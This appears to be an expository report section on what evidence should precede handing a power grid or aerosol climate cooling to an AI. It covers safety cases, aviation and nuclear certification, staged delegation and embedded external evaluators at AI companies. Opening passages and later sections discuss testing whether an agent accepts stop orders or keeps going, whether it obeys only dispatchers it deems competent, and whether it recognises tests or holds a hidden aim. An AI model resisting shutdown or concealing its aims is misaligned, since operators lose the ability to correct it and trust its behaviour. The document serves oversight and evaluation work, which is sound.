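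The same trials could measure how much practice dispatchers need. The company could have half of them run the grid by hand for one shift a month while the other half only watched the agent, and after two years compare how well each group handled the switch-offs. If even the dispatchers who had practised failed regularly, the company could no longer rely on people to take over and would need to treat the delegation as permanent.

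To test the agent's incentives, engineers could send it genuine stop orders in a realistic simulator at times when it predicted that stopping would be expensive. They could also vary what it believed about the dispatcher, telling one copy that she is usually right and another that she often makes mistakes. The off-switch game predicts that a confident agent would be less willing to stop if it believed she often made mistakes. If the agent never refused or quietly continued across 300 varied orders, and the copies behaved the same way, that would be good evidence that it accepts being stopped. If it obeyed only the people it considered competent, the company would have to depend entirely on a switch the agent could not reach.

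For aerosols, a second organisation could take over the flights for a few months each year, using its own aircraft and its own method of choosing the dose. Governments could also try stopping the flights entirely while the cooling was still below about 0.4°C. Neither trial could show whether governments would still be paying for the backup fleet 50 years later.

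## What would have to be shown before each step of delegation

Before handing a power grid to an AI, the grid company would need evidence about the AI's record, its limits, its aims and the fallback if it fails, because no single test could justify the decision. Somebody would then have to judge whether the evidence was enough. Industries with dangerous machinery present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specified use and setting.

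### Safety cases

Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 led to 167 deaths. Until then, inspectors had mostly checked platforms against detailed rules. Under the new system, each operator had to work out what could go wrong on its own platform and argue that its precautions were good enough. Inspectors then looked for flaws in the argument.

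A safety case for the grid agent might begin with the claim that it will cause fewer blackouts than dispatchers do. That claim would depend on narrower ones, for example that the simulator matches the grid and that the ordinary controls can take over. If the case needs six claims to be true and each has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 12%. If one claim is poorly supported, more evidence for the others wouldn't make up for it.

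People can also write a safety case to support a conclusion they already hold. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years, and so had not looked hard for faults.

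AI companies have started to borrow the idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each level of capability brings new complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. These documents would cover the training of a model, so a grid company would still have to write its own case for using one.

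### How regulators match the evidence to the harm

Aviation regulators demand more evidence as the possible harm grows. On a large airliner, they allow a failure that makes the crew's work significantly harder about once in 100,000 flight hours, but one that could destroy the aircraft must happen less than once in a billion. Testing can't demonstrate a rate that low, so the software standard, DO-178C, sets objectives for how developers write and check a program. It has 26 objectives for software whose failure would be a minor problem and 71 for software whose failure could bring down the aircraft.

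For the most critical software, testers must show that every condition in every decision the program makes can affect the result. This is a close check on ordinary software, which consists largely of "if this, do that" decisions. But a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition, so a few test runs could exercise every line of its code and leave nearly all of its behaviour unexamined.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is therefore writing separate rules for AI. It distinguishes AI that assists people, AI that works in a team with people, and advanced automation. In 2024 it published guidance for machine learning in the first two uses, and its first proposed rules cover the same two, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists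 advanced automation under continued exploration in the agency's plans for 2024 to 2027. EASA expects its proposal to keep aviation as safe as it is now, so AI is not held to a lower standard because it is new.

A highly capable general model would be even harder to certify. A summary on the personal site mefby quotes EASA's guidance that artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, which considers a system unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how it reaches its decisions.

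Nuclear regulators also vary how strict their requirements are. A British operator who claims that a safety system will fail less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed must build it to the strictest of three classes, while a claim of one failure in 50 needs only the least strict. In its 2023 AI plan, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes four levels of autonomy, from software that offers insights to software that operates without human intervention, and expects higher levels to need more scrutiny. American, British and Canadian regulators wrote in a joint 2024 paper that the care an AI needs depends on its autonomy and on the consequences of its failure. A grid agent that acts without approval would rank high on both.

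### Four requirements for designing a climate

Climate researchers have a shorter list. Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2015), in *Geoengineering as a design problem*, noted that most simulations had picked a way of cooling the planet and then looked at the results. They started from the climate they wanted and worked backwards. Any such design, they concluded, needs

- an explicit statement of its objectives;
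- a choice of what to adjust in order to meet them;
- a method for managing uncertainty;
- independent verification in a second climate model.

In one of their examples, carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year for 70 years. The controller had to keep the Arctic at its original average temperature and tropical rain at its original latitude by changing the sunlight that reached the Arctic and the Antarctic. Dimming the Arctic affected both the temperature and the rain, but changing Antarctic sunlight affected only the rain. The researchers could therefore use Arctic sunlight to control the temperature, then use Antarctic sunlight to correct the remaining shift in rainfall.

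The controller met both objectives in the model that Kravitz and colleagues had used to design it, but its results show why each item on their list is hard to satisfy. The Arctic's average temperature was right because parts of the ocean that were too cool offset land that was mostly slightly too warm. Moving the rain back required more sunlight over Antarctica, which nobody knows how to supply. The researchers had deliberately given the controller no information about what was feasible.

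To measure how strongly the climate responds, researchers raised and lowered the sunlight in a climate model in a slow cycle and tracked the temperature. One cycle at the frequency they were studying lasts about 31 years, and they needed two, so the experiment covered 63 simulated years. Researchers can run that experiment on a computer in advance, but nobody could run it on the Earth before deciding whether to begin. Even in the model, natural variation left an error of up to 59% in some of the weaker responses.

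Kravitz and colleagues then moved the controller to a climate model from another institution. In one model, dimming the Arctic alone would push the rain too far south, and in the other, not far enough, but feedback corrected the error in both. They cautioned that the difference between two models may not resemble the difference between a model and the real Earth.

Their controller was a few lines of arithmetic, so they had no reason to ask what it was trying to achieve or whether it would accept being switched off. The list for a capable AI has to include both questions.

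### The requirements for each step

The table lists what an AI would need before moving up a step. "Advising" includes preparing actions that a person must approve. The requirements in ordinary type come from Kravitz and colleagues, the cybersecurity agencies' guidance on industrial control, or Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for guaranteed safe AI. Those in italics are a synthesis of the evidence on testing, aims and fallbacks, and no regulator has adopted them as a set. The division into steps and the choice of who should do the checking are also part of the synthesis.

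| Step | What must be shown first | Who shows it | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unseen beside operators | Written goals, forbidden outcomes and permitted adjustments; no connection from the AI to the equipment | Whoever has authority over the goal, and the operator | *Any order that reaches the equipment ends the trial* |
| Advising | A method for managing uncertainty; success in a model its developers didn't use; *correct forecasts of how often near misses happen* | An independent laboratory | *A kind of near miss that the simulator never produced* |
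| Acting within fixed limits | *Advice that improves on the operators' own decisions; limits whose worst permitted action is survivable; ordinary controls that can take over at any moment* | The operator, with a regulator inspecting the trials | Performance below a level agreed in advance; *a failed takeover; a new model* |
| Acting without approval | *An aim that matches the goal and not merely the score; disasters rare enough once separate protection is counted; a named official who answers for the limits* | Outside evaluators who can examine the training, and the regulator | An expired approval; *any sign that the aim is wrong* |

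All four of Kravitz and colleagues' requirements arise before the AI has any control. Most of the later requirements concern problems that a readable formula doesn't have, such as a hidden aim.

The rules for returning to an earlier step of delegation should take effect automatically. An operator that has dismissed half its dispatchers will have strong reasons to explain away a near miss, so it should agree on what triggers a return while it can still manage without the agent.

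### The list applied to a power grid

A minister would first write down the carbon cap, whether imported coal power counts towards it, and which customers lose power last. The agent would then receive live data and produce schedules for a year without anyone carrying them out. An independent laboratory would replay the schedules in its own simulator.

That year would produce 105,120 schedules, but they would be far from independent trials, because weather and demand barely change in five minutes. If each day counts as one trial, 365 days without an overload would show only that the agent probably overloads something on fewer than three days a year. That may be good enough for advice that a dispatcher can refuse, but not nearly good enough for control.

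Once the agent was advising, the company could toss a coin before each shift to decide whether dispatchers saw its schedules. Suppose that dispatchers alone make a costly mistake in 10% of shifts and that good advice would reduce this to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431 shifts,

where 7.84 is the standard multiplier for an 80% chance at the usual 5% significance level. With three shifts a day, the trial would take between nine and ten months. A disappointing result could mean that the advice was bad or that dispatchers ignored good advice, so the laboratory would also need to score the schedules they rejected.

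Before the agent acted within limits, engineers would have to check what the limits permit in combination. Say the agent may move each plant's output by at most 5% from the schedule that the conventional software has calculated. With 60 gigawatts running, it could still remove

0.05 × 60 = 3 gigawatts

by turning every plant down at once. If the grid keeps enough reserve to survive a sudden loss of 2.8 gigawatts, a limit that looks cautious for each plant would permit a blackout. The company also needs a limit on the total, perhaps 1.4 gigawatts. This has to apply to the whole departure from the conventional schedule, because an agent that could remove another 1.4 gigawatts every five minutes would use up the reserve in ten. A rule like this is short and concerns well-understood physics, so engineers might be able to prove with a certificate that the agent can't break it.

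The carbon cap needs a limit that applies months in advance. In the December cold spell, saving the missing 2 million tonnes in eleven days meant doing without 19 gigawatts of gas generation around the clock. If the agent had spread the saving evenly from 1 January, it would have had to avoid only about 0.6 gigawatts at a time. The minister could therefore require it to keep 5 million tonnes, enough for such a spell, in reserve until 20 December. Because this would raise costs for no visible benefit in a mild year, a minister should make that choice and defend it.

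Present methods could meet every requirement up to this point, though it would take years. The evidence needed to let an AI act without approval isn't available yet. Researchers have tested models' aims on short coding tasks, but nobody has run such tests on an agent that manages a grid through a whole year. By the rule of three, the agent's own record would be far too short to show that disasters are extremely rare, so that claim would depend mostly on separate protective equipment.

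Frequent updates create another difficulty, because developers replace their models every few months. A year of running unseen, nearly a year of advising and two or three years within limits add up to about four or five years. If every new model had to repeat every stage, none would ever complete them all. The old model could stay in charge while its replacement ran unseen, but the replacement would be out of date long before it finished that stage.

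Aircraft makers avoid this problem by rarely changing certified software. A grid company could do the same with an AI if it had the right to keep running a model after the developer had moved on to newer ones. It would give up the improvements in those newer models, some of which might make the grid safer. Or it could focus mostly on the parts that stay the same when the model changes, such as the limits and backup controls. Much of the evidence about those parts would carry over to a new model, but evidence about the agent's aims would not.

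### The list applied to stratospheric aerosols

The same requirements look very different for a controller that chooses how much reflective material aircraft release each year.

| Requirement | Can present methods meet it? |
|---|---|
| Written goals from someone with authority | No; governments have no agreed way to choose them |
| A choice of what to adjust | Partly; climate models favour different latitudes, and nobody has delivered particles at scale |
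| A method for managing uncertainty | Yes in simulations, where yearly feedback works well |
| Verification in a second model | Partly; models can be compared, but they share data and assumptions |
| A period of running unseen | Only in simulations, since there is no programme to run beside |
| Limits whose worst permitted result is survivable | Partly; a small total dose limits the harm of a sudden stop, but regional effects are uncertain |
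| Another way to choose the dose | Yes; a committee could use a simple formula |
| An aim that matches the goal | Not yet |
| Disasters shown to be rare | No; there is one planet, and each trial takes years |

Modellers could replace the period of running unseen with a harder kind of simulation. One team would secretly alter the physics in a climate model, so that the controller had to manage an "Earth" its designers had never studied. The controller would receive only the yearly measurements that satellites and weather stations might provide. Failure would make it unfit even to advise, but success would show only that it could cope with the surprises that team had thought of.

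Limits on the dose run into a conflict between stopping safely and learning anything. Parker and Irvine's figures imply that a programme could stop overnight without a severe termination shock if it provided no more than 0.4°C of cooling. In the four models that Lee and colleagues compared, each million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year gave about 0.11°C, so the largest safe dose would be about

0.4 / 0.11 ≈ 3.6 million tonnes a year.

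Such a small dose would have effects that are hard to see. Suppose a region's rainfall naturally varies by about 10% from year to year, and this dose reduces it by 3%. Averaging over n years shrinks the natural variation by the square root of n, so the change would stand out from chance only after about

(1.96 × 10 / 3)² ≈ 43 years.

Doubling the dose might reduce the region's rainfall by 6%, which scientists could detect in about 11 years, but it would also produce twice as much cooling as anyone could safely stop overnight. With a dose small enough to stop safely, scientists would therefore need decades to detect the effect on that region. Even these estimates are optimistic, because they assume that scientists already know what the rainfall would have been without aerosols.

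Better AI could reduce some of these problems by improving the climate models, but it couldn't provide other planets to test on or get people to agree on a goal. With present methods, the evidence could at best justify using an AI as an adviser. A programme might also let an AI act within limits on narrow tasks, such as dividing a dose that a committee had already approved among aircraft and flight days. Engineers could check that work within weeks. Letting an AI choose the yearly dose without approval would gain very little, since a committee has months to decide.

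### Who does the checking

A grid company and the developer that sells it an AI agent both have an interest in finding that the agent works. The nearest thing to an independent laboratory for grid AI is a programme at Idaho National Laboratory called Testing for AI Grid Resilience. Huffman (2025), in *TAIGR*, writes that it began with a two-day workshop for utilities, suppliers, regulators and academics. Many suppliers were keen to bring AI tools to market but acknowledged having no systematic way to evaluate the risks.

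The laboratory has a full-scale test grid that runs at up to 138 kilovolts. Engineers can feed an AI false data there, or attack it, and see what happens to real equipment. Such tests would be especially useful for checking the limits and the ordinary controls, because simulators may leave out the delays and quirks of physical devices. A test grid is far too small to reproduce a collapse across a whole country. Under the plans Huffman described in August 2025, testing would follow a published method reviewed by outside experts, but it would be voluntary, so a supplier with a weak product could decline to take part.

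A different group of people should check the AI's aims, because this requires access to the developer's training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only a finished model will miss a great deal. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, it may recognise the tests, and much of the risk depends on how well the company monitors it. Outsiders who tested only the finished grid agent couldn't find out whether faulty emissions meters had caused it to be rewarded for the wrong thing in training.

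In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what it looks for in evaluators, including expertise and having no equity in the company. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto METR's findings, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that it can require METR to remove certain sensitive ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that under earlier, stricter terms Anthropic could have blocked their review altogether, though it removed nothing.

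METR soon tested the new arrangement by studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, and allowed them to say so. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, declined to give a committee of British MPs the full version. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

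In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators used their freedom to disagree with Anthropic. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A minister could learn something useful from such a published disagreement without seeing the evidence, but she would have to take METR's word for the rest.

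OpenAI's arrangements, announced in November 2026, are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

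Critics told NPR that this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that only two assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic had made a similar admission in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which also notes that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Accenture helps companies deploy AI, so it is less detached from the industry than a nonprofit.

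These evaluators study general models inside the companies that make them, while Idaho's engineers plan to test products on a grid. Neither covers the whole safety case. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a way to connect the two, by having developers state specific safety claims that evaluators then try to verify or falsify. A grid regulator could collect such claims from the developer, the laboratory and the grid company, and look for gaps between them. The regulator would need a legal right to see the unredacted evidence, as nuclear inspectors have for confidential designs, because a voluntary agreement with a developer can't guarantee that access.

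### The cost of waiting

If an agent could run the grid more cheaply and with less gas, requirements that take years to meet would leave people paying higher bills and breathing dirtier air in the meantime, while the planet kept warming. Andy Bochman, a grid strategist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Huffman that AI is "too efficient to overlook, too helpful to ignore". The present system, which blacked out Spain and Portugal, never had to meet such requirements either.

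How much delay costs depends on how much of the benefit arrives at the lower steps. Suppose an agent with full control would cut the grid's emissions by 5 million tonnes a year, one within limits by 4 million and one that only advised by 2 million. A year running unseen, a year advising and three years within limits would then forgo

5 + 3 + (3 × 1) = 11 million tonnes

compared with full control from the start. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. If a hundred grids of this size waited in the same way, the extra warming would be about 0.0005°C. Higher bills and air pollution are therefore stronger reasons to hurry than the climate is.

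The shares in that example are guesses, though the savings Google's cooling AI made within narrow limits offer some support for them. Advice may deliver less of the benefit than its supporters hope, since Google's operators found applying it by hand too much work. Limits could also be a greater drawback on a grid than in a data centre, because they might stop a good agent from acting unusually in an emergency, when its help would be most useful.

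A grid company could measure this by having the agent work within its limits while also recording the schedule it would have chosen without them. The laboratory could then estimate the difference in cost and emissions. If the difference stayed small for several years, nobody would have much reason to take the final step. If it was large, the company would have a specific reason to ask for wider limits and would know which ones to widen.

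For aerosols, waiting could do much more harm, since a decade without cooling means another decade of worsening heat. But that harm bears on whether to cool the planet at all. If governments decided to begin, a committee that set the dose with the simple feedback rule and took an AI's advice could start just as soon as an AI with control of the dose could.
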